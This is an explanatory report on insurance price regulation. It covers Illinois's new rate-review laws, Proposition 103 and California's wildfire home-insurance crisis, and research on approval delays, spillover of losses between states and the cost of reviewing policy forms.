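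When the pandemic kept drivers at home in 2020, car insurance prices fell by 4.4% in Illinois, more than in any other state. The ten largest insurers then raised prices there by 36.4% over 2021 and 2022. Prices rose by similar amounts in other states as repair costs went up, so Illinois's lack of advance review does not explain most of the increase.

A 2023 Illinois bill would have introduced prior approval, required hearings on personal insurance increases above 7%, and banned the use of age, gender and credit scores in pricing. It did not become law. Capitol News Illinois reports that Governor Pritzker called for legislation after State Farm announced an average home insurance increase of 27.2% in 2025.

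State Farm said it paid $1.26 in total costs for every dollar of home premiums in 2024, according to CBS News' *New Illinois law would let state insurance department reject excessive rate hikes*. On that year's figures, it needed a 26% increase to break even. But the year included $638 million in hail claims, which a reviewer would normally average over a longer period. A department with the power to review the increase might therefore have allowed much of it but disputed the rest.

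The Illinois Senate passed a bill in autumn 2025, but it fell four votes short in the House (The Real Deal, *Illinois lawmakers revive bid to rein in insurance rates*, 2026). Both houses approved separate home and car insurance bills in May 2026, and Governor Pritzker signed two bills in August.

Insurance Journal's *Illinois Passes Legislation to Give Insurance Department Oversight of Rate Changes* (2026) describes the terms the legislature approved. If a hearing upholds the department's objection to a home insurance rate, the insurer must refund the premiums it has collected. Home insurers must also give customers 60 days' notice before raising a renewal premium by 10% or more. Under the car insurance bill, the department has 40 days to notify an insurer of a problem, and the insurer can then ask for a hearing.

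These terms are closer to a use-and-file system with refunds than to prior approval, because insurers can collect the new premiums before the dispute ends. The home insurance law takes effect in July 2027, so there are no results yet.

### Germany, 1994

European law required Germany to end advance approval of insurance contracts in 1994. The timing is useful for researchers because Germany did not choose the date in response to a crisis in its own insurance market. But the same European reforms made it easier for foreign insurers to compete there, which could also have affected prices.

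Berry-Stölzle and Born (2012), in *The Effect of Regulation on Insurance Pricing*, studied how the end of prior approval affected the unit price of property and liability insurance. They found that approval had not kept prices above the competitive level overall. After it ended, prices fell significantly in highly competitive lines of insurance, but increases in the other lines offset this.

The study concerns approval of policy forms, so Germany is better evidence on approving a product's terms than on approving its price. Standard contracts make it easier for customers to compare prices, and more varied wording might weaken price competition in markets with few companies. That could explain the mixed result, although Berry-Stölzle and Born's price estimates alone don't establish it.

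### Price control and advance review

Before the American reforms, officials had held down average prices, subsidised some drivers at others' expense, or both. Insurers then left or sent drivers to the residual market. The reforms ended or loosened these controls and subsidies, but most kept some form of advance review. A regulator can review prices in advance without holding down the average or making some drivers subsidise others.

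| Reform | Before | After | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, 1999 | Prior approval | Approval only for changes above 7% | Subsidy phased out; more freedom to choose customers |
| New Jersey, 2003 | Approval for changes outside a narrower band | Approval for changes above 7% | Easier exit; more freedom to refuse drivers |
| Massachusetts, 2008 | State-set maximum prices | Insurers file their own prices and wait for a review period | More freedom to refuse drivers; new residual market plan |
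| District of Columbia, 1996 | Prior approval | File and use | No major companion reform reported by Mirel |

In Massachusetts, the commissioner accepted the first insurers' filings after what she called "painstaking review", according to Insurance Journal (2007). Competition began because each company could propose its own price, even though officials still reviewed it first. Grace classifies Massachusetts as a prior approval state after the reform, while the NAIC classifies it as file and use.

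Derrig and Tennyson's national comparison also separates the effect of ordinary price regulation from that of the Massachusetts subsidies. They found that claims were higher than expected in Massachusetts, but not significantly higher in the average state that regulated prices. Weiss, Tennyson and Regan did find a significant increase under regulation after accounting for how states choose their laws, so it remains unclear whether ordinary regulation raises claims. California has also required prior approval since Proposition 103 without the same loss of insurers.

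The District of Columbia provides the most direct evidence on ending prior approval, but its regulator had been unusually strict about approving rates. Legislatures had the most reason to change the law where regulation had gone badly, so the places that ended prior approval aren't representative of all states that have it. Ending it might change very little where officials already approve most requests quickly.

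## California since Proposition 103

California has required prior approval for car, home and business insurance since voters passed Proposition 103 in 1988. Supporters of approval point to the state's car insurance, which became slightly cheaper over the next decade while prices rose elsewhere. Opponents point to its home insurance, where large companies have stopped taking new customers and hundreds of thousands of homeowners depend on the residual market.

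### What voters passed

Before 1988, insurers in California could change their prices without approval. *The Causes and Consequences of Rate Regulation in the Auto Insurance Industry* (Jaffee and Russell, 1998) reports that the commissioner could act against excessive rates but rarely did, because the inquiry ended once the market was found to be competitive. A driver could pay twice as much as someone across the street.

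Total car insurance premiums in California rose from $4.3 billion in 1984 to $7.3 billion in 1987 (Powell, Lehmann and Adams, *Rethinking Prop 103's Approach to Insurance Regulation*, 2023). Lawsuits were one cause. In 1979 the state's Supreme Court had allowed people injured in a crash to sue the other driver's insurer for handling their claim unfairly (a third-party bad-faith suit). Car liability cases in the state's main trial courts rose by 82% between 1980 and 1987.

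Five rival insurance measures were on the ballot in November 1988. Only Proposition 103 passed, with 51.1% of the vote.

| Provision | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Prior approval | The commissioner must approve rate changes and may not take competition into account when judging whether a rate is excessive. |
| Elected commissioner | Voters choose the commissioner every four years. The governor used to appoint one. |
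| Rollback | Insurers must cut rates to 20% below their November 1987 level and hold them there for a year. |
| Rating factors | Car insurers must give most weight to driving record, then miles driven, then years of experience. Other factors need approval. |
| Good drivers | Car insurers must accept them and give them a discount of at least 20%. |
| Intervenors | Members of the public may challenge a filing, and the insurer pays their costs if they make a substantial contribution. |

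In most states, only the insurer and the department take part in a routine rate review. In California, an intervenor can bring its own actuary to dispute the insurer's forecast. Supporters say this balances the insurers' specialists, since no single customer has enough at stake to hire an actuary. Powell and colleagues doubt that the system is worth its cost. Harvey Rosenfield wrote the proposition and founded Consumer Watchdog, a frequent intervenor, which means his group can earn fees from a procedure he designed. Its objections may still be right, but resolving them takes time either way.

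Challengers can force a public hearing on any personal insurance rate increase above 7%. *FAIR Plan growth slows below 2%* (California Department of Insurance, August 2026) described a 6.9% increase for the insurer USAA as "on par with thousands of other rate approvals" over 30 years. An insurer that needs 20% may therefore ask for 6.9% and request more later. Its prices would then lag behind its costs even if the department approved every request.

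Insurers fought the rollback in court, and the state's Supreme Court ruled that they were entitled to a fair rate of return. Refunds eventually came to $1.3 billion, according to *Why Not the Best?* (Hunter, 2001), a report for the Consumer Federation of America. A full 20% cut would have been worth about $1.5 billion on 1987 car premiums alone, and the rollback also covered home and business insurance.

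### Why car insurance became cheaper

Hunter compared changes in California with changes in the whole country.

| Car insurance, 1989 to 1998 | California | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Average spending per car | −4.0% | +27.6% |
| Liability premium | −13.0% | +25.4% |
| Collision premium | +6.1% | +24.2% |
| Comprehensive premium | +0.2% | +27.7% |

California also avoided the troubles of New Jersey and Massachusetts. The share of its insured drivers in the residual market fell from 8.4% in 1989 to 0.3% in 1999. Jaffee and Russell studied the state again for the book that Cummins edited. According to Brookings' summary, they found that insurers did not leave, the residual market did not grow, and regulators did not suppress rates.

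Jaffee and Russell's main explanation was that the cost of claims fell sharply. They attributed some of the fall to the good-driver discount, which is part of Proposition 103 but could exist without prior approval, and more of it to stricter enforcement of seat-belt and drunk-driving laws and the end of third-party bad-faith suits. The courts ended those suits in 1988, the year of the vote, so any resulting savings would look like effects of the proposition in a simple before-and-after comparison.

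Hunter's figures for each type of cover fit this explanation fairly well. If each premium had grown at the national rate, a Californian with all three types of cover would have paid about $275 more in 1998. About $200 of that is for liability cover, the type that fewer injuries and lawsuits would make cheaper. Fewer injuries and lawsuits can't explain why comprehensive premiums stayed flat in California while rising 28% nationally. Regulation may have held those premiums down, or thefts may have fallen.

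Insurers' profits are harder to reconcile with the idea that regulators forced prices down. Hunter reports that car insurers earned an average yearly return of 16.0% in California in the 1990s, compared with 10.9% nationally. Premiums seem to have fallen by less than claims did. Hunter also complains that for about six of those years the commissioner refused to enforce the proposition fully, which makes it difficult to attribute the savings to strict enforcement.

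Four insurance trade associations commissioned a reply, Appel's *Analysis of the Consumer Federation of America Report "Why Not The Best?"* (2001). It estimates that Californians paid $8.6 billion to $13.0 billion more over the decade than they would have in a competitive market. The estimate depends on a model built for one side of the dispute, but Hunter's own profit figures also suggest that prices could have been lower.

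Later estimates are even further apart. Supporters claim that the proposition saved drivers $154 billion between 1989 and 2015, while Powell and colleagues estimate a loss of nearly $25 billion. Their institute receives money from companies on both sides of the issues it studies. Both estimates depend on a guess about what premiums would have been without the law. The R Street Institute (2018), a critic of the proposition, points out that California requires unusually little liability cover, so drivers' bills there look low partly because they buy less insurance.

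Lower premiums probably helped more people get insured. Jaffee and Russell found that among California's 58 counties in 1990, those with 10% higher premiums had about 8% fewer insured cars per person. Hunter reports that the share of uninsured drivers, estimated from accident claims, fell from 23.2% in 1989 to 14.2% in 1997.

### The car insurance freeze of 2020 to 2022

During the pandemic, the department pressed insurers to return money to customers because fewer people were driving. It later calculated that insurers should have returned 17% of premiums for March to September 2020, rather than the 9% they did return. Powell and colleagues report that the department approved no car insurance rate filings between May 2020 and October 2022, although more than three quarters of the state's car insurers had asked for increases.

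A rate freeze made sense while few people were driving, but it continued after traffic had returned. Insurers could not openly refuse good drivers, so some looked for other ways to limit sales, such as advertising less or demanding more of the premium up front. Drivers affected by these tactics are not counted in the residual market, so the size of that market would understate the damage.

Proposition 103 allowed the freeze but did not require it. The commissioner could have approved increases as driving and repair costs recovered.

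### How home insurance prices fell behind wildfire risk

Home insurers faced a further problem because the state's pricing formula limited what they could count as a cost. For wildfires and other catastrophes, the regulations required them to use an average of their own past losses over at least 20 years. They could not base the overall price on a catastrophe model, a computer simulation of possible fires and the damage they would do.

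Averaging losses over many years keeps one terrible year from doubling everyone's premium, and it works well if the risk is stable. Suppose an insurer's wildfire losses were $100 per home in 18 of the past 20 years and $2,000 in the other two. The average is $290. If a hotter climate and more building near forests have raised the expected loss to $500, the insurer can expect to lose $210 per home per year at the permitted price. The average will catch up only after more wildfire losses have been added to it.

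The formula also left out most of the cost of reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy against very large losses. It calculated rates as if the insurer carried the whole risk itself. Consumer advocates had a reason to support this, since reinsurance prices can rise after a hurricane in Florida and Californians would then pay for the increase. But an insurer with many homes in fire zones needs reinsurance to stay solvent, and under the old rules each new customer added a cost that the premium did not cover.

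### Insurers retreat

For years the formula did little visible harm. California's home insurers made a combined underwriting profit of $10 billion from 1991 to 2016, according to Powell and colleagues. They then lost $20 billion in the fires of 2017 and 2018.

In 2019, insurers declined to renew 36% more home policies than the year before. Many owners turned to the FAIR Plan, California's residual market for property, which the state requires insurers to run. It sold more than three times as many new policies as in 2018. The state responded by temporarily banning insurers from dropping customers near major fires. These bans covered about 800,000 policies at first and nearly 2.4 million by November 2022. They protected existing customers but gave insurers another reason not to accept new ones, as New Jersey's exit rules had done in car insurance.

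State Farm, the state's largest home insurer, stopped selling new home policies in 2023. By September that year, companies with 63% of the market had announced that they would stop or limit new sales.

| September | FAIR Plan policies | Value of insured property |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 272,000 | about $220 billion |
| 2025 | about 647,000 | $696 billion |
| 2026 | 698,307 | $773 billion |

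The latest figures come from the California FAIR Plan's *Key Statistics & Data* (2026), and the approximate ones are calculated from its growth rates. The plan covers some commercial buildings as well as homes.

In January 2025, two fires destroyed nearly 17,000 structures in and around Los Angeles. The FAIR Plan could not pay all its claims, so it charged insurers $1 billion, according to the Independent Institute's *Why California's Home Insurance Market Collapsed* (2025), which blames Proposition 103 for the crisis. Insurers share such charges roughly in proportion to their sales, so a large FAIR Plan makes it riskier for any company to sell more policies in the ordinary market.

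After the fires, State Farm's California home insurer asked for an emergency rate increase averaging 22%. In May 2025, Commissioner Ricardo Lara allowed 17% before a full hearing, on condition that the company refund the difference if a smaller increase was found to be justified. Regulators can therefore act quickly under prior approval in an emergency and correct mistakes through refunds, but here the commissioner did so only after the insurer's finances had deteriorated badly.

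### New rules and the position in late 2026

Lara completed a set of new regulations, the Sustainable Insurance Strategy, in December 2024. Home insurers may now use catastrophe models, which the state reviews, and include reinsurance costs in their prices. In return, they must commit to selling in areas with high wildfire risk. Sumagaysay (2026), in *Insurers say they're starting to write new California homeowner policies*, lists three ways to qualify:

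- An insurer can bring its share of the market in high-risk areas up to 85% of its statewide share. A company with 10% of the state market would need 8.5% there.
- It can increase its policies in those areas by 5%.
- It can increase its policies by 5% by taking customers out of the FAIR Plan.

Prior approval remains in force. Without voter approval, the legislature can amend Proposition 103 only by a two-thirds vote and only to further the measure's purposes, so Insurance Commissioner Ricardo Lara changed the pricing formula instead.

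The department reported that 11 groups of home insurers had committed to stay and grow in California by August 2026. It also reported that the FAIR Plan grew by 1.9% in the second quarter, the slowest rate since 2022. The value of property in the plan rose by 11% in the year to September 2026, after a 52% rise the year before.

These figures fit Lara's claim that the market is recovering, but they don't show that the new rules caused the change. Growth would have slowed anyway once most of the owners whom insurers had dropped were already in the plan. Future falls in membership will also be harder to interpret, because some owners may leave when they can't afford the plan's higher prices. CBS News' *California FAIR Plan rates jump nearly 30%* (2026) reports that the plan raised prices by an average of 29.1% in autumn 2026.

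Consumer Watchdog searched the insurers' filings and found that the companies had promised only 12,189 new policies since January 2025, while requesting or securing $571 million in rate increases. That is fewer than two new policies for every hundred in the FAIR Plan. Only five of the ten companies that asked for increases had promised to sell more, though some of the others said they already met the 85% test. The department called the count "incomplete and premature" but had not published its own. Companies can also sell more or fewer policies than they promised.

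In November 2026, voters elected Jane Kim, a consumer advocate, to succeed Lara. She plans to review his rules and wants the state to insure existing homes against wildfire, while private companies continue to cover other risks. *Incoming California Commissioner Kim to Review Lara's Insurance Reforms* (Jergler, 2026) reports that participation would be mandatory and that premiums would depend partly on each home's risk. The plan needs support from the legislature and the governor.

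*New California Insurance Commissioner's Bold Plan For State-Run Wildfire Insurance* (Ding, 2026) describes a proposed fund of $3 billion to $6 billion, some of which would be spent making homes more fire-resistant. Insurers lost several times as much in 2017 and 2018, so the fund would need reinsurance, borrowing or public money to survive similar years. A publicly owned insurer could not choose to leave the market, but someone would still have to cover its losses if premiums were too low.

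### Rules, fires or insurers?

In 2001, Litan concluded from California's experience with car insurance that price regulation need not do harm if costs are falling and the rules are not very strict, but that when costs rise it will "almost by definition" suppress prices. Home insurance after 2017 largely supports this conclusion. The car insurance freeze is also consistent with it, though with less visible damage.

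"By definition" is too strong, because a regulator can approve higher prices as expected costs rise, and Lara's new rules let insurers charge for risks that the old formula left out. The harm depends on how far the permitted price falls below the expected cost. When costs fall, the previously approved price more than covers them, so the problems of a slow or rigid system become apparent only when costs rise.

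Consumer advocates put more of the blame on the companies. Kim said in her victory speech that insurers "have been profiting for way too long" while raising premiums and cancelling cover. Excess profit is a weak explanation for the retreat from home insurance, since two years of fires cost insurers twice their underwriting profit from the previous 26 years. Those figures leave out investment income, but even Hunter's report, which favours the proposition, puts home insurers' average return in the 1990s at −0.9%. The complaint about claims handling has better support. A state investigation found that State Farm had mishandled hundreds of claims, including by underpaying or by denying claims for smoke damage. These findings are a reason to supervise insurers' conduct more closely, whatever system the state uses for prices.

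Climate losses are a better alternative explanation. After 2017, insurers would have charged more or sold fewer policies in the most dangerous places under any law, and residual markets for home insurance also grew nationally. Without price limits, more owners could have found private cover, but some could not have afforded it. A fair test would compare California with a state that had similar fire risk and looser rules, which the FAIR Plan's figures don't allow.

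Advocates also blame insurers for slow approvals, saying they submit incomplete filings that reviewers can't judge. Lara's 2023 plan supports both sides, since it included enforcing the requirement that insurers submit complete filings and hiring more staff to review them.

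## Evidence from rate filings: delay, refusal and spillover

Filing records show the price increase an insurer calculated it needed, the increase it got and the number of days in between. Researchers can use them to measure how strict a department is in practice, rather than inferring it from the name of its law.

### How long approval takes

The Insurance Research Council, which insurers fund, reported in 2025 that home insurance filings took over 40% longer to approve in 2024 than in 2010. California was the slowest state, with an average of 321 days, twice its 2018 figure. The share of filings in which insurers received less than they requested rose by more than 10 percentage points. The council's *Rate Regulation in Personal Auto Insurance* found that between 2010 and 2023 the average wait grew from 39 days to 54, and the share of filings in which insurers received less than they requested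 grew from 17% to 27%.

The council argues that slow approval is making car insurance less competitive. Market concentration did rise by about 9% in car insurance, but it fell by 14.6% in home insurance, where approval had slowed about as much. Slow approval alone therefore can't explain both changes. As in the strictest car insurance states, the fall may partly reflect large companies, such as State Farm in California, pulling back. More home insurance also moved to the surplus lines market, especially in prior approval states. Companies in that market cover risks that ordinary insurers decline, and mostly set their prices without approval.

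Milliman (2025), an actuarial consulting firm, lists average waits for selected states. The table groups the firm's car insurance figures for the year to June 2025 by the NAIC's labels.

| System | Jurisdictions listed | Average wait | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | 12 | 94 days | Mississippi, 23 | California, 234 |
| File and use | 13 | 69 days | New Mexico, 7 | Maryland, 203 |
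| Use and file | 6 | 33 days | Wisconsin, 9 | Iowa, 61 |

Prior approval is slower on average than file and use, but waits vary far more within each group than between the two averages. Maryland and Texas, which don't require approval, took far longer than Alabama and Pennsylvania, which do. The consequences of waiting also differ by state. Milliman counts a filing as approved once the department marks it "filed" or "acknowledged", so an insurer in Texas may already be charging the new price while the review continues.

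These averages leave out filings that are still waiting. Milliman puts California's average at 197 days for car insurance filings approved in 2021, less than the year before. Yet Powell and colleagues found that the department approved no car insurance rate filings in 2021. Milliman's figure includes motorcycles and recreational vehicles, which may explain the discrepancy. The average rose to 245 days in 2023 and 269 in 2024, after the freeze on car insurance approvals had ended.

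Milliman puts the average wait for California home insurance rate filings in 2024 at 299 days, while the council puts it at 321. Milliman's figure had fallen since 2022, when it was 371 days.

We can't tell from an average review time whether the insurer, the department or something else caused the delays. Milliman warns its clients that regulators ask more questions about filings that overlook a state's requirements. The American Academy of Actuaries (2026), a professional association, notes that understaffing can lengthen reviews. Rising repair costs probably also led insurers to request larger rate increases, which give reviewers more to check.

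### Measuring strictness

Oh, Sen and Tenekedjieva (2022), in *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance*, used home insurance filings from 2009 to 2019 to measure "friction". They compared the rate change that would meet an insurer's actuarial goals with the one it received after review. For example, an insurer might calculate that it needs a 10% increase in each of two states, but receive 4% in one and 9% in the other. They ranked the states by how far insurers fell short and divided them into high, medium and low friction groups.

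The measure could mislead if insurers inflate their calculations. Shan Ge of New York University raised this objection to an early version of the study, in a presentation titled *Discussion of "Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance"*. Insurers that expect a regulator to cut their requests may ask for more, and the regulator may cut the requests because it expects them to be inflated. A state where this happens would look strict even if insurers got the prices they needed. Ge also suggested that prices in strict states might have been further above costs to begin with, which would give insurers less reason to raise them.

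Oh and colleagues partly address this in their December 2022 draft. They found little sign that insurers inflated their requests, and no more sign of it in strict states than in lenient ones. Insurers also earned lower profits in strict states, which would be unexpected if regulators were only removing the inflated part of requests. But profits depend on reported losses, and Ge pointed to evidence that insurers manipulate those to win larger rate increases.

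Competition could also produce a gap between the increase an insurer needs and the one it gets, since an insurer may ask for less to keep its customers. Niami (2026), in *Homeowners Insurance*, a presentation for an insurers' trade association, reported that the gap between calculated and actual increases was larger in use and file states than in prior approval states. Regulators can't easily be the cause of the gap in use and file states. The profit test doesn't rule out competition as the cause, because strong competition would lower profits too. Oh and colleagues ran separate tests and concluded that differences in competition did not explain their main results.

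### One insurer in many states

Oh and colleagues then compared the same insurer's price changes in different states after losses. This avoids comparing a cautious company in one state with an aggressive one in another. After losses in a strict state, an insurer was less likely to file for a rate change there than after losses in a lenient state, and the change it received was smaller.

They also found that losses in strict states led insurers to raise prices in lenient states. The draft illustrates this with a hypothetical insurer that operates in two strict states and two lenient ones.

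| Where the losses happen | California (strict) | North Carolina (strict) | Virginia (lenient) | New Hampshire (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Little change | Little change | Prices rise | Prices rise |
| Virginia | Little change | Little change | Prices rise | Little change |

Another possible explanation is that insurers learn from disasters, but this would account for only the top row of the table. Insurers may learn from a destructive hurricane in Florida that a type of roof is weaker than engineers thought, and they would then have good reason to charge more for such roofs everywhere. Strict states might block those increases while lenient states allowed them, which would produce the top row. But insurers should also learn something about New Hampshire from a disaster in Virginia. Learning could explain the bottom row only if losses in strict states were more informative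 than losses in lenient ones.

The order in which insurers file could also matter. Milliman advises companies in a hurry to file first in the states that approve fastest, so price increases may appear there first. This doesn't explain the bottom row either, since a company in a hurry after losses in Virginia would presumably file early in New Hampshire too.

Joakim Weill of the Federal Reserve still had doubts about using insurers' losses as the starting point, because a company's losses partly reflect its own decisions about whom to insure. In comments also titled *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance*, Weill (2023) recommended using only the losses that natural disasters would predict. He also wanted to know how much of the measured friction came from the states and how much from the particular insurers operating in them. Although he said none of the study's results was a "bullet-proof natural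 experiment", he found it "extremely convincing" because several results with different weaknesses supported the same explanation.

### Neighbouring ZIP codes

Because states differ in their exposure to storms and fires, Oh and colleagues also compared ZIP codes on either side of borders between strict and lenient states, where houses a few miles apart face nearly the same weather. They used prices for one standard contract, so differences in coverage couldn't affect the result.

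When a disaster hit both sides of a border, the same insurer raised its prices more on the lenient side. The test for spillover from distant disasters combined three comparisons: prices before and after the disaster, on the strict and lenient sides of the border, and at insurers with and without a lot of business in the place it hit. Prices rose more on the lenient side, and only at insurers heavily exposed to the distant losses.

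That last finding makes learning less plausible as an explanation, because insurers without customers in California can also learn about a California fire. But an exposed insurer has its own detailed claims records, and might learn more from them than a competitor could from public reports. The border comparison also covers only some places, so Oh and colleagues rely on the filings to show that the pattern is general.

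### Why losses in one state would raise prices in another

It isn't obvious why an insurer would behave this way. A profit-maximising insurer should already be charging the most profitable price in Virginia, and a fire in California doesn't change that price.

Oh and colleagues favour the explanation that insurers can't easily raise new capital after large losses. A price increase brings in cash quickly because most customers stay for at least a while, but it drives some away over the following years. An insurer short of capital may raise prices even though doing so would normally lose it money, but it can do this only where regulators allow the increase and competition is too weak to take most of its customers.

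### The size of the effect, and insurers' exits

In the 2022 draft, prices in strict states grew by 4 percentage points less than prices elsewhere. Oh and colleagues estimated that prices in strict states would have grown by 13 points more under the other states' looser rules, and that prices in the other states would have grown by 10 points less without the spillover. Together, these changes would have made price growth about 20 points higher in strict states than elsewhere.

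Niami's comparison gives a much smaller figure, with increases only about 1% lower in prior approval states. But it groups states by the name of their law, not by how strictly they regulate. And if increases were 1 point lower every year, the gap in prices would grow to more than 10 points after eleven years.

The *Journal of Finance* has since published a revised version of the study, *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance*. Its abstract confirms the spillover but gives no percentages, so the 13 and 10 points remain the draft's estimates. The revised study predicts how strict each state is from its written rules and bases its estimates on that prediction. Insurers can't change the rules by padding a request, which answers much of Ge's objection. The method still assumes that the rules affect prices only by making regulation stricter. In car insurance, states with costlier claims were more likely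 to adopt regulation, and a similar pattern in home insurance would weaken that assumption.

The draft called exits, cancellations and refusals to renew "relatively rare", especially among large insurers, and treated this as part of the explanation, because companies that stay in a strict state have to cover their losses somehow. The published version finds that the growing gap between prices and risks increased exits from strict states. These findings are compatible, since exits can be uncommon overall but more common in strict states. State Farm's decision to stop selling new home policies in California also came after the draft.

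If exits are increasing, the spillover may not last. Mike Goldman of the consulting firm Perr & Knight told regulators in May 2026 that withdrawal is the final stage, when an insurer can no longer make up its losses elsewhere. His slides, *Cross-Subsidization in Homeowners Insurance*, call the evidence for spillover between states "inferential", because the transfers can't be observed directly. The cost of a residual market is easier to trace, because the plan bills insurers for it.

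### Regulators and insurers deny it

State regulators reject the idea that homeowners in one state pay for disasters in another. In June 2026 a task force set out their case in a draft paper, the NAIC's *U.S. Homeowners Insurance Rate Regulation* (2026). NAMIC (2026), an insurers' association, reports that the task force was still discussing comments on the draft in August.

The NAIC's research centre had looked for signs of spillover in three small sets of filings:

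- 11 filings in Iowa, from before and after a 2017 hailstorm in Minnesota
- 8 filings in Virginia, from before and after hurricanes Harvey and Irma in 2017
- 16 filings in Virginia, from before and after the 2018 California wildfires

None of the filings included losses from another state, and the researchers found no changes in method that would have passed such losses on indirectly. One insurer in Iowa raised its profit allowance from 6% to 7%, but two others cut theirs.

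The wildfire check is the most useful because California is the strict state and Virginia the lenient one in the draft's example. But an insurer can recover money lost in California from Virginia customers without mentioning California. If its calculations support an increase of 10% and it would normally ask for 6% to keep customers, it can ask for 9% instead. The researchers compared calculated and requested increases, but 16 filings are too few to reveal a small average shift. The NAIC describes the work as "limited in scope".

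Part of the dispute is about definitions. The NAIC counts a subsidy between states as structural only if it affects the whole market and prices are unjustifiably low in one state and unjustifiably high in the other. An insurer that moved from 6% to 9% would still be within what its calculations supported, so the change would not meet this definition, even though customers in Virginia would be paying more because of a fire in California.

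Niami argues that subsidies between states would make insurers' results more alike across states, whereas in 2025 claims and expenses ranged from 39.9% of premiums in one state to 203.2% in another. But such subsidies seem to make results differ more. Suppose insuring a home costs $100 in both a strict state and a lenient one, and the insurer charges $90 in the strict state and $110 in the lenient one. Costs are then 111% of premiums in the strict state and 91% in the lenient one. Without the subsidy, both would be 100%.

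New York's legislature evidently thought that insurers might try this, since state law directs the regulator to check whether any part of a rate is an attempt to recover losses from another state where a referendum, law or regulation required a general price cut. California's Proposition 103, with its 20% rollback, was such a referendum.

### When a refusal is correct

Some regulators suspect subtler methods. According to minutes in the NAIC's *2026 Summer National Meeting* (2026) materials, Nevada's representative, Gennady Stolyarov, said that the state's wildfire risk was at least a hundred times lower than California's, and that its most destructive wildfire had affected 29 homes. Yet some large insurers, he said, had initially proposed bigger rate increases in Nevada, where they were already making double-digit profits, than in California.

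Stolyarov suggested that an insurer could do this without breaking actuarial standards, for example by assuming that claims will grow by 7% a year instead of 3%. The hypothetical car insurer that needed an 8% increase had assumed 3% annual growth over 35 months. With 7% growth and everything else unchanged, the same formula gives an increase of 21%. Niami disagreed, saying that regulators should pursue any actuary who did this and that the central question was whether there was evidence of such subsidies in practice.

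Nevada's regulators cut some of the proposed increases and estimated that the cuts saved customers substantial sums. Those cuts would make Nevada look stricter on the friction measure whether or not the insurers' original figures were reasonable. If 3% was the better forecast, a department that cut the hypothetical request from 21% to 8% would have approved exactly the price the insurer needed.

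## New products and the cost of compliance

Filing records don't include products that insurers decided not to propose. If an insurer drops an idea because approval would take too long, it files nothing, so researchers have no date or price to study. This helps explain why economists have many estimates of how approval affects prices but very few of how it affects innovation.

Molk (2025), in *Barriers to Insurance Innovation*, instead examines products that no insurer sells, such as homeowners' protection against a general fall in local house prices, which many people would presumably want. Molk mainly blames reinsurance. A new type of policy initially brings in too little money to interest the few giant reinsurers. Their contracts usually last a year, so a reinsurer that helped develop a product could lose the business to a cheaper rival once the product succeeded. State review adds to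 the problem, partly because a new product has no claims history to justify its price.

Molk leaves testing this theory to later research. But house-price cover is missing from lenient states as well as strict ones, which suggests that approval isn't the main obstacle. This is weak evidence, because an insurer that expected long delays in several large states might not develop a product at all.

### Reviewing the product instead of its price

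Policy form review is the closest that insurance regulation comes to approving a new technology, because it judges the product itself. A rate reviewer asks whether $1,000 is a reasonable price for a home policy, while a form reviewer asks what the policy covers and whether its wording could mislead the customer. States may require or prohibit particular terms, or set a minimum level of cover. Texas, for example, reviews forms to keep out wording that is "unjust, unfair, inequitable, misleading, or deceptive" (Liu, 2019, *Policy Form and Rate Regulation in the Property-Liability Insurance Market*).

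States can use prior approval, file and use, or use and file for forms, just as they do for rates, but they have often been stricter about forms. Between 1992 and 2014, the average insurer collected 64% of its premiums under prior approval of forms and 31% under prior approval of rates. A state can therefore let insurers set their own prices while deciding what they may sell.

Customers can compare prices, but they may not discover an exclusion until the insurer refuses a claim. *Reevaluating Standardized Insurance Policies* (Schwarcz, 2011) found that home policies differed significantly in what they covered, and that even sophisticated customers couldn't get sample policies to compare before buying. Advance review of policy forms protects these customers from some bad terms, but it had not made every policy alike.

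Critics argue that form approval delays new products and reduces variety. Customers can get help choosing policies in other ways. After Germany ended form approval in 1994, private companies began rating insurance policies. *Product Ratings as a Market Reaction to Deregulation* (Meyr and Tennyson, 2015) studied these companies' ratings of disability insurance and found no sign that the ratings were systematically too generous.

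### One insurer's waits in 1999

The most direct measurement of innovation comes from Richard Butler's 2002 chapter on form regulation in the book Cummins edited. Butler used 1999 data from one national commercial insurer and, according to Liu, found that products took longer to go from form filing to sale in states with strict form review.

All the data came from one company, so differences between companies can't explain this result. But another insurer might have had a different experience, and states generally regulate personal insurance more strictly than the commercial insurance that Butler studied. The data also can't show how many products the company abandoned, or whether the longer reviews improved the policies.

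Butler pointed out that a business can sometimes get the same protection from a financial security as from an insurance policy. An investment bank can sell that security without form review. Strict review may therefore move some new ideas to another market rather than stop them.

Insurers and their suppliers still complain about delay. In PropertyCasualty360, Sean Halverson of the software company Guidewire argues that slow approval stalls products such as parametric flood insurance, which pays out when a measurement such as water depth passes a set level. Regulators are used to judging products by their past claims, but parametric insurance relies on live data. The problem is plausible, but the article doesn't compare launch dates in strict and lenient states, so it doesn't measure the delay.

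### What strict form review costs

Liu's dissertation measures the cost of compliance rather than the delay. Insurers pay staff, lawyers and consultants to prepare their forms, but they don't report this spending separately or break down their expenses by state. Liu therefore examined how an insurer's general expenses changed with the share of its business subject to prior approval of forms.

Suppose an insurer collects half its premiums for a line of insurance in a state that requires approval of forms and half in a state that doesn't, so 50% of that business is under strict review. If the strict state drops its requirement, the share falls to zero. If the insurer's expenses also fall compared with those of other insurers, the difference may be the cost of strict review. Twenty-two states loosened form review for at least one line during the study. Liu also compared lines within the same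 company and year, since a state may require approval for home insurance but not for business insurance.

The basic equation was:

general expenses ÷ premiums = b × share of premiums under strict form review + adjustments

The adjustments accounted for strict rate review, the size of the business, and differences between insurers, lines and years. Liu's most cautious estimate of b was 0.010. On average, 58% of an insurer's premiums in a line were under strict form review, which raised its expenses by about 0.6% of premiums. General expenses averaged 19% of premiums, so this was a 3.1% increase in those expenses. Liu puts the cost at $265,000 a year for an average insurer in one line, and $1.8 billion for the whole industry.

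In personal insurance, general expenses were about 12.6% higher under prior approval than under looser systems, most of which still require insurers to file their forms. The evidence for an increase in commercial insurance was weaker. Liu did not measure the benefits to customers.

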